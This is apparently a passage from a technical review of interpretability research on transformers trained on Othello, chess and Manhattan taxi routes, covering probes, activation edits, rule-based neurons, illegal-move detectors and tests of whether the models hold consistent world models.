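A probe may find information that the network never uses. For example, linear probes could read the state of 73% of squares from the untrained Othello-GPT's activations, even though 93% of its top move choices were illegal. To test whether a trained network uses its board information, researchers change the activations until the probe reads a different position, while leaving the written game unchanged. They then check whether the network's predicted moves are legal in the new position.

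Li and colleagues changed the colour of a single disc in each test. They ran a game through Othello-GPT as far as the fourth layer and adjusted the vector for the latest move in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They then repeated the procedure at every later layer. Without this repetition, the network can undo the edit. In one example, they changed the colour of the disc on C4, but one layer later the probe's output showed the original colour again. The new colour persisted after further edits in deeper layers.

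They tested 1,000 boards that legal play could produce and 1,000 that it could not. For a board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones on that list plus the legal ones missing from it. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure but a much simpler edit, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The table shows the average number of errors, with legality judged on the edited board.

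| Study | What the edit did | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Changed a disc's colour, possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Changed a disc's colour, impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Changed a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Removed a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Removed the signal that a disc had just flipped | 1.69 | 0.49 |

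Errors on this measure come in pairs, because the list of moves has a fixed length and each illegal move on it replaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of positions had any error, and an average of 0.02 means at most 1%. The edit to the flip signal was the least reliable and could have failed in up to 24% of positions.

No training game could have led to the impossible boards, so the network could not have memorized which moves follow from them. But this doesn't show that the network applies one general rule, because a large set of local rules, each covering a few squares, might also handle a strange board as long as every line on it looked familiar.

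Li and colleagues used the same method to find which squares a prediction depends on, editing one square at a time. In the synthetic model, the probability of the top move depended mainly on the squares that made it legal. In the championship model, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense for a network that has learned to predict good moves.

### How often the edits failed in chess

To remove a piece from the chess model's internal board, Karvonen edited its activations. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. The pawn was still on c2 according to the PGN record. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn.

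Without the edit, only 40.5% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the changed board, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves to 92.0%. For the 8-layer network, it raised the share from 41.0% to 90.4%.

The share of legal moves would also have risen if the edit had only discouraged the network from moving the pawn, which could explain some of the improvement. A better test is whether other pieces start to use the empty square, and some did. Of the edited 16-layer network's moves, 92.0% were legal on the changed board but only 85.4% on the original one. At least 6.6% were therefore legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving to the square where the pawn had stood. Discouragement alone cannot explain this modest share.

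The remaining 8% of moves were illegal even on the changed board, compared with about 0.1% when the unedited network played on the original one. The edit therefore moved the network towards the new position but made it much less reliable. One reason is that removing the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's readings. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength separately in each position, about 98% of moves were legal, but that is an upper bound because the search used the legality of the resulting moves to pick the strength.

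Karvonen also intervened on player skill, by averaging the activations from 2,000 games between strong players, subtracting the average from 2,000 games between weak ones, and adding the difference to the network's activations. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, the 16-layer network's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The skill probe had classed 99.4% of these random-start games as the work of weak players, so the network may have played badly in them because it was imitating weak players, rather than because it represented the board poorly.

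### Where the board is readable but edits have no effect

The success of an edit depends heavily on the layer. In the 8-layer chess network, Karvonen's edits succeeded 7.7% of the time when applied only to the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last.

Hazineh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello with a different test. They took a position with two possible next moves, played one, and changed the activations at a single layer to match the board that the other move would have produced. If the network used that layer's representation of the board, its predictions should have resembled those it would have made after the other move. On average over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although the probes there were close to their most accurate.

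When an edit in the deepest layers fails to change the network's moves, the network may still have used the board earlier. Li and colleagues point out that an edit this late leaves too little computation to work out new legal moves. The board information may remain in the activations after the network has used it, so a probe in the last layer can read it even though it no longer affects the answer.

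The same problem affects the most quoted result on small networks. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board from their one-layer model's activations, but editing this representation did not change the predictions as expected, so they concluded that the model does not use it. Edits did work in a model with four layers and a single attention head. In the one-layer model, however, the edit came after the only layer, when little remained except the final step that turns activations into move scores. The result shows that later steps don't use board information that a probe can read, but the test would have missed any use within the layer.

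Nanda and colleagues studied timing without editing the model's activations. For each position, they found the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the most probable moves were exactly the legal ones. Early in the game, the correct board usually appeared at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30 on, the order was sometimes reversed, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern was similar when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal.

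They suggest that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves late in the game, when few squares remain empty and most of those are legal. Changing a disc's colour after move 30 still worked, though, averaging 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network may therefore find some moves by a shortcut and then use the board to refine its predictions. A successful edit shows that the board can influence the moves, but not that every legal move depends on it.

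### Tests on other model families

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, objected that probes can pick up spurious correlations and reveal little about how the information fits together. They trained seven kinds of model on Othello, both with and without pretraining on ordinary text: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of synthetic games, all of them had an illegal-move rate below 0.1%, so Othello-GPT's ability to play legally clearly did not depend on one design. With the full championship set, the rates ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%.

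Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other instead of reading individual squares. They fed two models the same games, learned a linear map from one model's final activations to the other's, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 100% when two vectors point the same way. Across seven pairs of models and both kinds of game, the similarity was 69% to 93% when the method was given activations already matched by moment in the game, and 73% to 97% when it had to find the matches itself. They regard this as "considerably stronger evidence" for a world model than the earlier probes.

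It seems weaker to me than a good intervention.

Two networks given the same moves could have similar activations because both record those moves, even if neither works out the colours of the discs. The models in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games. After that much training on synthetic games, between 24% and 38% of their moves were illegal, so what they shared was not an accurate representation of the board. The experiment still suggests that different designs come to process Othello games in similar ways.

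### Shared structure in the probes

The usual set of linear probes treats "my disc on d3" and "my disc on e3" as unrelated facts, each with its own direction. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried a probe with shared parts. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each possible content, and a map M that turns the activations x into a table linking the two. The score for content c on square s is

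score(s, c) = rₛᵀ M(x) f_c

The same vector for "mine" now has to work on all 64 squares. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, this probe has 56,582 weights, 58% as many as the ordinary linear probes. It still gets 99% of squares right, whereas compressing the ordinary probes to a similar size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%. The smaller probe therefore stays accurate because it separates squares from their contents, and not just because the original weights were compressible.

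The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which Othello-GPT is never given. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares account for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, that share was 24%, so some of the pattern comes from the games and the probe, but not all of it.

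Lee and colleagues also edited 1,000 held-out positions by changing a disc's colour or removing it, and found almost no errors with either kind of probe, even when they combined several edits. For each position they tried edit strengths from 0.25 to 2.5. As with Karvonen's 98%, results from such a search are better evidence that a suitable edit exists than that one fixed setting would work everywhere. They explicitly do not claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and contents separately, only that its linear directions can be broken down this way.

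Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on 20,000 games. On held-out positions, the linear probe was 99.4% accurate and the one with shared parts was 99.2% accurate. To test how a single move changes the reading of a single disc, they found 1,000 positions in which one legal move would flip exactly one disc and another legal move by the same player would leave that disc alone. The game up to that point was the same in both cases, so any difference in the reading could come only from the choice of move.

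The readings for the disc differed by about 14 logits on average, where a difference of 3 means odds of 20 to 1. The probe's training data included most of these games, so the size of the gap may not hold for new games. But the comparison directly tests state tracking, because the network has to represent how a move affects a disc on a square other than the one played.

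## How a trained network works out which moves are legal

Editing a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board changes the moves it predicts, so some part of the network must turn the board into a set of legal squares. Each layer of the network begins with attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes only the current move's vector. Each MLP in Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's 512 numbers, and if the sum is high enough, the neuron fires and adds its own fixed direction to the vector.

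### Rebuilding the board with local rules

An ordinary Othello program updates the board after each move by adding the new disc and flipping the trapped ones. A transformer cannot easily do this because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains, an attention head can read earlier positions in the move list only at its own depth in the network. If the network finishes working out the board after move 29 in its sixth layer, the first layers that process move 30 cannot use the result. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to rebuild much of the board from the move list at each move.

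A trained network seems to work out which moves are legal by using many small rules, an account known as the "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which earlier researchers had found in neuron 421 of the second layer. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs.

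The rule is often right because a disc on A4 tends to trap discs along the row. It doesn't need to check whether D4 is occupied, since D4 is one of the four squares filled at the start. But it also doesn't check colours. If B4 already belongs to the player who moved, nothing in the row flips, and the neuron may push the network's estimate of C4 and D4 towards the wrong owner, which other neurons then have to outweigh. The rule covers only one row, so the network needs another neuron for the same pattern one row down.

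The network probably does not rely on local rules alone. Singh and colleagues mention other work that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, and these circuits do not follow local rules. A neuron that responds to a flip may also do something other than record it. Of the four neurons that best indicated a flip on G2, only two wrote the square's new owner into the activations.

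The network seems to keep just one easily readable copy of the board. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes after the sixth layer, and the probes got 99.4% of squares right. The researchers then deleted the directions the probes used and trained new probes, which got 33% right. They describe this as no better than chance, but always answering "empty" should score higher unless the score gives equal weight to a square's three possible contents, so the exact figure is hard to interpret. The drop still suggests that later layers have no second linear copy to use.

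### From the board to the legal squares

The legality rule in Othello is easy to write as a list of patterns. Each combination of an empty square, a direction and a number of trapped discs is one pattern, which gives 960 patterns for the 60 playable squares, or 16 per square on average. One pattern for C1, for example, is:

C1 is empty AND D2 is the opponent's AND E3 is mine

A square is a legal move if any of its patterns is present, so a complete set of neurons that detect these patterns would apply the legality rule perfectly if the network's representation of the board was correct.

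Singh and colleagues looked for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts how strongly the neuron fires from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether D2 holds an opposing disc. The questions could be about the contents of any of the 64 squares, the latest move or the discs that had just flipped. They fitted the trees on 6,000 games and judged them by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree explains.

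In the sixth layer, 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%, had a tree with an R² above 0.7. Neurons with readable rules were concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, while the first five seemed mainly to work out the board state. This matches other work, summarized by Cao and colleagues, that computed provisional move scores by applying the network's final step to the activations of earlier layers. The scores of legal moves rose gradually from layer to layer.

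The other 55% of neurons may follow rules too. A pattern with three opposing discs involves five squares, which is too many for a tree limited to four tests. Some neurons may also respond to continuous quantities or work in groups, and fitting one tree per neuron would miss both.

### Switching the neurons off

A tree can predict a neuron's activation well even if the neuron has no effect on the moves the network predicts. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the activations of the neurons that the trees predicted well with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers.

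They also tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They then switched off all neurons whose trees responded to one of the patterns, and compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was.

| Effect on the square | Legal through the disabled pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
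|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Fell below 1%, leaving out the central 4×4 squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons clearly affect the patterns their trees describe. Singh and colleagues put the effect at roughly 5 to 10 times that of the control, but this holds only for the strictest measures and with the central squares excluded. The average drop in probability was less than twice the control's.

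In 71% of cases, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability even though the neurons for its only tested pattern were off, so the network must have other ways of recognizing that the move is legal. Turning off these neurons also rarely made the network rank an illegal move above a legal one. In a position with K legal moves, the network's K most probable moves were still all legal 99.4% of the time. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees miss some mechanisms.

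### One network with two sets of rules

An illegal move can come from a correct board and the wrong rules. Othello-GPT learned only one game, so it cannot show how a network chooses between rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on pairs of games, with 20 million random games of each. They combined ordinary Othello with three variants:

- **NoMidFlip** has the same start and the same test for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If a player traps three discs, the middle one keeps its colour.
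- **DelFlank** starts from a different position, lets players move next to any of their own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them.
- **Iago** is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

All the networks came close to the best possible predictions for both of their games without keeping a separate board for each. When Chawla and colleagues edited the board with probes trained on the other game, the edits worked nearly as well as with the game's own probes. For Othello and Iago, the network had learned the same board despite the different names. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of the whole set, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

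Sharing a board creates a problem when a list of moves is legal in two games but leads to different positions. The best prediction is then a weighted mixture:

P(x | s) = P(g₁ | s) · L₁(x)/N₁ + P(g₂ | s) · L₂(x)/N₂

Here s is the list of moves so far, and P(g₁ | s) is the probability that it comes from the first game. L₁(x) is 1 if move x is legal in that game and 0 otherwise, and N₁ is the number of legal moves there. If both games are equally likely and the first has ten legal moves, a move legal only in the first should get a probability of 5%. Even a perfect predictor will sometimes propose an illegal move, because the moves so far do not show which rules apply.

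In the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the two games' rules to a short path. The MLP in the fourth layer marks the squares whose contents would differ between the games, one attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal on, and the MLP in the fifth layer processes it further. To test the path, they took sequences of moves that were legal in both games and measured the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Othello's share of that probability was 48%. Intervening on the path to favour Othello raised the share to 68%, and intervening to favour NoMidFlip cut it to 1%. The same intervention on another attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

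Disabling the path reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. An ordinary legality test would barely detect the damage, because the two games usually allow the same moves.

The network for Othello and DelFlank handled ambiguity differently, in effect settling on Othello. Random DelFlank games soon contain moves that Othello forbids, and only about 19 in 20 million would still be legal in both games at move 10. In games that did stay legal in both, probes got about 99% of squares right for the Othello board but only about 67% for the DelFlank board. Pushing the second layer's activations towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank figure to 77%, so the network had not lost the ability to compute that board.

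Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games, with one network design and one random seed. It is still unknown how a network would divide its capacity among many rule sets, some of them rare.

### Three ways to break the rules of Othello

Cao and colleagues studied illegal moves in the original Othello-GPT and sorted them by the rule they break. An illegal move can be to an occupied square, to an empty square without trapping any of the opponent's discs, or to a square that is legal only for the opponent. The third kind also traps nothing, but it suggests a mistake about whose turn it is.

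They also used the probabilities that the network gave to illegal moves in its 1,000 generated games to calculate the chance that a game had contained an illegal move by a given point. This chance reached 7.1% at move 58, an average risk of about 0.13% per move. A larger share of the games, 11.5%, actually contained an illegal move. One likely reason is that the calculation leaves out each game after its first illegal move, so the later averages come from games in which the network was less prone to error.

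One experiment tested whether the network's activations reflect whether a move is illegal. In random legal games, one move was replaced with an illegal one, and the activations after the sixth layer were recorded at that move. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy on new games, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also identified which rule was broken, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

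The probes did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because occupancy is the easiest thing about the board to work out from a list of moves. Whatever the reason, a fact can be easy to read from a network even when it is harder to detect that a move contradicts that fact.

These probes show that the network processes illegal moves differently from legal ones. But the researchers chose the moves, and the probes read the activations after the network had received them, so the results do not show that the network detects its own mistakes or could have used this information before moving.

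### Detecting violations from the size of a step

A probe needs examples labelled as legal or illegal. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs only legal games for comparison. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next. If zₜ is the activation vector at move t, the step length is

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

which is the ordinary distance between two points, but in 512 dimensions. Step lengths vary over a game, so the detector compares each one with the average μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at the same move number in legal games:

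gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

Because of the minus sign, g is high when a step is shorter than usual. The final score compares the four values from move t onwards with the four before it:

Sₜ = √(m/2) · [(gₜ + … + gₜ₊ₘ₋₁)/m − (gₜ₋₁ + … + gₜ₋ₘ)/m], with m = 4

A high score means the steps became unusually short at move t. The formula also uses the next three moves, so the detector can only flag a violation three moves later.

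Cao and colleagues report the step-length detector's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen legal move. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The step-length detector reached about 0.68 overall, with 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. The linear probe, which was trained on labelled examples, reached 0.94.

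Cao and colleagues then tried the same formula on the output of sparse autoencoders. A network can store more features than it has numbers by letting their directions overlap, which makes the raw activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features by rewriting each vector of 512 numbers as a combination of items from a dictionary of 8,192. Training penalizes it for using many items at once. They compared eight types of autoencoder, matched so that each used roughly 220 items per move, and several beat the raw activations. The best, a gated autoencoder, reached an AUROC of about 0.75. They selected it from the eight using the same 500 games that produced this score, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

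It is uncertain how well the dictionary items match features that the network uses. Game models allow an unusually good check because the true board is known. One test measures whether a single item tracks each fact, such as "D3 is mine", and another measures how well all the items together can rebuild the board. On the second test, the eight autoencoders' F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, even though they used similar numbers of items. *Mechanistic Indicators* lists broader concerns about the method, including features that split into several items or reflect statistical accidents.

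The detector's scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily, with or without an autoencoder. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the raw activations, the detector caught 66% of violations but also flagged 32% of legal moves. Othello-GPT makes about one illegal move in 500 when it generates its own games. If these errors resembled the inserted ones, the detector would raise about 240 false alarms for every violation it caught.

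The result is also only correlational, as Cao and colleagues point out. They did not change the step length to see whether this affected legality, and they do not explain why illegal moves should lead to shorter steps. Part of the signal may come from the test itself, which replaced one move and kept the rest of the original game, although those later moves might no longer be legal. The legal comparison moves were substituted in the same way, which reduces this problem, but an illegal substitute may disrupt the rest of the game more than a legal one.

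### Whether many local rules amount to a world model

People who accept these findings can still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a world model, because they define the term differently. Chawla and colleagues use it for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. Othello-GPT meets this definition, even if it computes the board in an untidy way. Others expect a world model to include compact, general rules for how the state changes.

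Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes a careful case for the generous reading. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorizing it, if stable links connect the parts of the model to the thing, and if the system can use the model to make predictions. The test for memorization compares lengths of description:

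L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, L(H) is the length of a hypothesis about the data, and L(D | H) is the length of what must still be specified once the hypothesis is known. A lookup table saves no length because it grows with the data. Freeborn adds that the saving must come from regularities that hold beyond the training sample.

A bag of local rules passes this test easily. The 960 legality patterns stay the same whether the training set has a thousand games or 20 million, and they apply to games that nobody has played. Freeborn also argues that a model need not use the same mathematics as the thing it models, as long as it preserves the relevant structure. Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game and its board by these standards.

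*Mechanistic Indicators* considers the reasonable objection that the Othello board may be something only the researchers see. An expert could pick out jet streams in a climate model's output, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. The paper replies that the board can be read in a simple linear form, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that editing the board representation changes the network's moves. The edits are the strongest evidence. The closeness of neighbouring squares' directions is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues found traces of a board-like arrangement even in probes trained on random projections of the moves.

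The best case for the stricter reading comes from the same two works. *Mechanistic Indicators* distinguishes tracking the state of the world, which it credits to Othello-GPT, from grasping a principle. Its example of grasping a principle is a small network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorized its training examples. Later it treated the numbers as rotations of a circle, and this one procedure gave the right answer for every pair, including pairs that were not in its training examples. Neuron 421, by contrast, handles one move on one row and is sometimes wrong.

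Freeborn accepts much of this criticism. According to the same paper's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", deep learning systems often do understand things, but through fragments that are locally reliable and share few general principles. On this view, Othello-GPT can have a real model of the board without the unity that people expect of someone who knows the rules.

Some of the local rules are better than the word "heuristic" suggests. A complete list of the patterns that make a move legal is exactly equivalent to the rule in the rulebook. But at least some of the rules for flipping discs are guesses that other neurons must correct. A network built this way can track the board well and still fail where its rules have gaps or add up to the wrong answer.

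If Othello-GPT applies one general rule for trapping discs, its mistakes should not depend much on a line's position on the board. If it relies on separate rules, its mistakes should cluster around particular squares and line lengths, especially ones that were rare in training. Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves by the rule broken and by move number, but not by square or pattern, so their results do not show which kind of rule the model uses.

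## Whether legal play rests on one consistent board

A network that tracks one consistent board should treat a position the same way regardless of which moves led to it. Othello-GPT's collection of local rules does not guarantee this, because different move orders can trigger different rules. Ordinary legality tests rarely check for it, since they score one move at a time, usually in games that resemble the training data.

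### Legal moves without a board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a simplified Connect Four to show how little a legality test can reveal. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a line of four has no effect. A move is illegal only if its column is full. Their "model" picks a column at random and ignores the game completely. If each column holds 1,000 discs and every combination of heights counts equally, the share of positions with no full column is

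(1000 / 1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

Any move is legal in all of these positions, so the model passes the test more than 99% of the time without any information about the board.

The test fails because two positions can allow the same next moves and still differ in what they allow later. Vafa and colleagues build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. For any two states that such a system needs to keep apart, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, as these two chess histories illustrate:

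```
History A   e2e4 e7e5
History B   e2e4 e7e5 e1e2 e8e7 e2e1 e7e8
```

Both histories leave the pieces on the same squares with White to move, but the king moves in history B have ended both sides' castling rights. The legal next moves are still identical, because a knight and a bishop block White from castling. The earliest difference comes on the fifth move, counting both sides: after g1f3 b8c6 f1e2 g8f6, White can castle with e1g1 in history A but not in history B. Testing only the next move therefore could not show whether a model had registered the king moves.

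Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole game if it gets the set of legal next moves exactly right after every sequence of moves. But a model that is almost always right about the next move may still be far from doing so.

### Compression and distinction

They therefore test longer continuations. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives each move a probability above a 1% threshold.

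Sequence compression uses two histories that reach the same position, such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 3.Bb5. The model should accept the same continuations after both. The test samples 30 continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any move in any of the 30, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

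Sequence distinction uses histories s₁ and s₂ that reach different positions, q₁ and q₂. Let W(q) be the continuations that are legal from position q, and L(s) those that the model accepts after history s. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and B′ the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. With "\" meaning "but not in", the two scores are

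recall = |B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|

precision = |B′ ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B′|

Recall measures what share of the real differences between the positions the model detects, and precision measures what share of the differences in its output are real. A chess model that missed the king moves in history B would accept castling after both histories, which would lower its recall. The random Connect Four model accepts everything after every history, so it has perfect compression but zero recall. A model with one consistent board should do well on both tests.

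### Othello models under the new tests

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to Li and colleagues' synthetic and championship versions of Othello-GPT.

| Othello model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Synthetic games | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The synthetic model behaves almost as if it had a single board. The championship model failed the compression test on almost every pair, even though its most probable move is legal about 95% of the time in ordinary games.

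The test itself may partly explain the score of zero. The researchers took the histories from random games, so they tested the championship model on openings that strong players may never choose. The test is also strict, since a model fails if a move has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other. And because move order may reveal something about the players, a model of human play can be right to make different predictions after two move orders that lead to the same board. A perfect predictor of championship games could therefore track the board exactly and still fail. Random games contain no such clues, and each legal move in them usually has a probability well above the 1% threshold.

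A second experiment avoids these problems by counting only illegal moves. The model played whole games, but the researchers replaced some of its moves with "detours", which were either random legal moves or the legal moves the model ranked lowest. The table gives the share of games without an illegal move.

| Chance of replacing each move | Championship, random detours | Championship, lowest-ranked detours | Synthetic, random detours | Synthetic, lowest-ranked detours |
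|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

At a 1% chance per move, only about 45% of 60-move games would contain a detour, but 34% of the championship model's games with random detours contained an illegal move. One unexpected move was therefore often enough to lead to an illegal one. The model's perfect score without detours shows only that it plays legally when it chooses every move itself.

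### A good map that fails the compression test

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. Each intersection corresponds to a board position, and a turn is legal if a street leads that way. The model trained on random walks chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and a probe identified the current intersection in 99% of cases. The model also scored almost perfectly on distinction. But it scored only 50% on compression, and a map reconstructed from its routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions. The researchers concluded that the model had not recovered the street map.

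The compression score depends heavily on the threshold. In a separate set of runs, it rose from 16% with a threshold of 10% to 79% with a threshold of 0.01%, where distinction recall was still 97%. With a threshold of one in a million, compression reached 99%, but recall fell to 11%. No threshold gave the model perfect scores on both tests, though some made it look much better than the headline figure did.

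Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the random-walk model's activations. From these they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the encoded position, the model usually chose a turn that was correct for the new intersection. In all 146 of the compression-test pairs they examined, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection for both histories, including the 94 pairs on which the model failed the test.

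The failures arose later, during the continuations. Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations. Compression fell from 98% to 17% and illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand, although the shared intersection was still readable in 99.8% of cases. A low compression score can therefore mean that a model loses track of its location on a long and unusual route, even if it initially represented the two histories as leading to the same place.

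Interference seems to cause most illegal turns. The model stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another can be stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Adding the correct position to the activations after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 52% to 69%. Some failures remained, so a weak position signal may not explain all of them.

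Other training methods also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 71% on the taxi data for a model trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports an improvement from training a model to predict several tokens at once.

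### Enough of the board to move legally

A network might also keep only the facts about the board that affect the next move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this idea with Othello in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They took a Mamba network (an alternative to the transformer) that had learned to predict moves and trained it further to output the full board. Many of the boards it produced were wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

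They also assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and taught trained models to predict the labels from a small number of labelled games. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two histories that reach the same board, even if it has never seen that board's label. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708, so Othello training had not made the transformer more likely to give the same answer for histories with the same board. It did make the model more likely to give the same answer for different boards, and all the trained models did this most often when the boards had the same legal moves.

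These results may not carry over to Othello-GPT. The top moves of this study's models were legal only about 90% of the time, far less often than the synthetic Othello-GPT's. A model may also represent the board but not use it for a new task. But the finding fits the way a transformer works. It rebuilds much of the position from the move list on every turn, so it can ignore a disc that doesn't affect the next move and work out its colour later. The probes show that Othello-GPT still represents nearly all the discs, which is more than it needs for the next move.

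Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. If the model confuses two of these intersections, the turn it picks is often still legal. This makes the error less harmful, but it also hides the error from any test that counts only illegal moves.

### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

András Balogh and Márk Jelasity took a more direct approach in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They ask whether a model is sound, meaning that its chosen move is legal after every legal history:

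m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal history s that allows a further move

A model is sound if the move it chooses, m(s), is always in the set of legal moves, W(s), even if it ignores most of them. Balogh and Jelasity require only soundness because theoretical work has shown that examples alone are not enough to learn the exact set of valid sequences, even for fairly simple languages, while learning to produce only valid sequences is possible in principle. Soundness also needs no probability threshold, and one illegal move disproves it.

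The researchers trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Each model had 86 million parameters (adjustable weights). Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One method was ordinary next-token prediction, and another taught the model to give equal probability to every legal option. The other two methods added a linear board probe to each of these and trained it together with the network.

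Each test began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's own training data. The model then played Black, always choosing its most probable move, against an opponent that made only legal moves. For each legal move a after history s, the opponent calculated a score f(a) and played the move with the highest score. If M(b | s) is the probability that the model gives to move b, the five opponents were:

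- **Illegal-move search:** f(a) is the highest probability that the model would give to any illegal reply after a. This opponent looks one move ahead for the reply most likely to break the rules.
- **Board-error search:** f(a) is the error of a board probe after a, so the opponent tries to make the probed board as wrong as possible.
- **Detours:** f(a) = −M(a | s), which selects the legal move the model considers least likely. This is the method of Vafa and colleagues.
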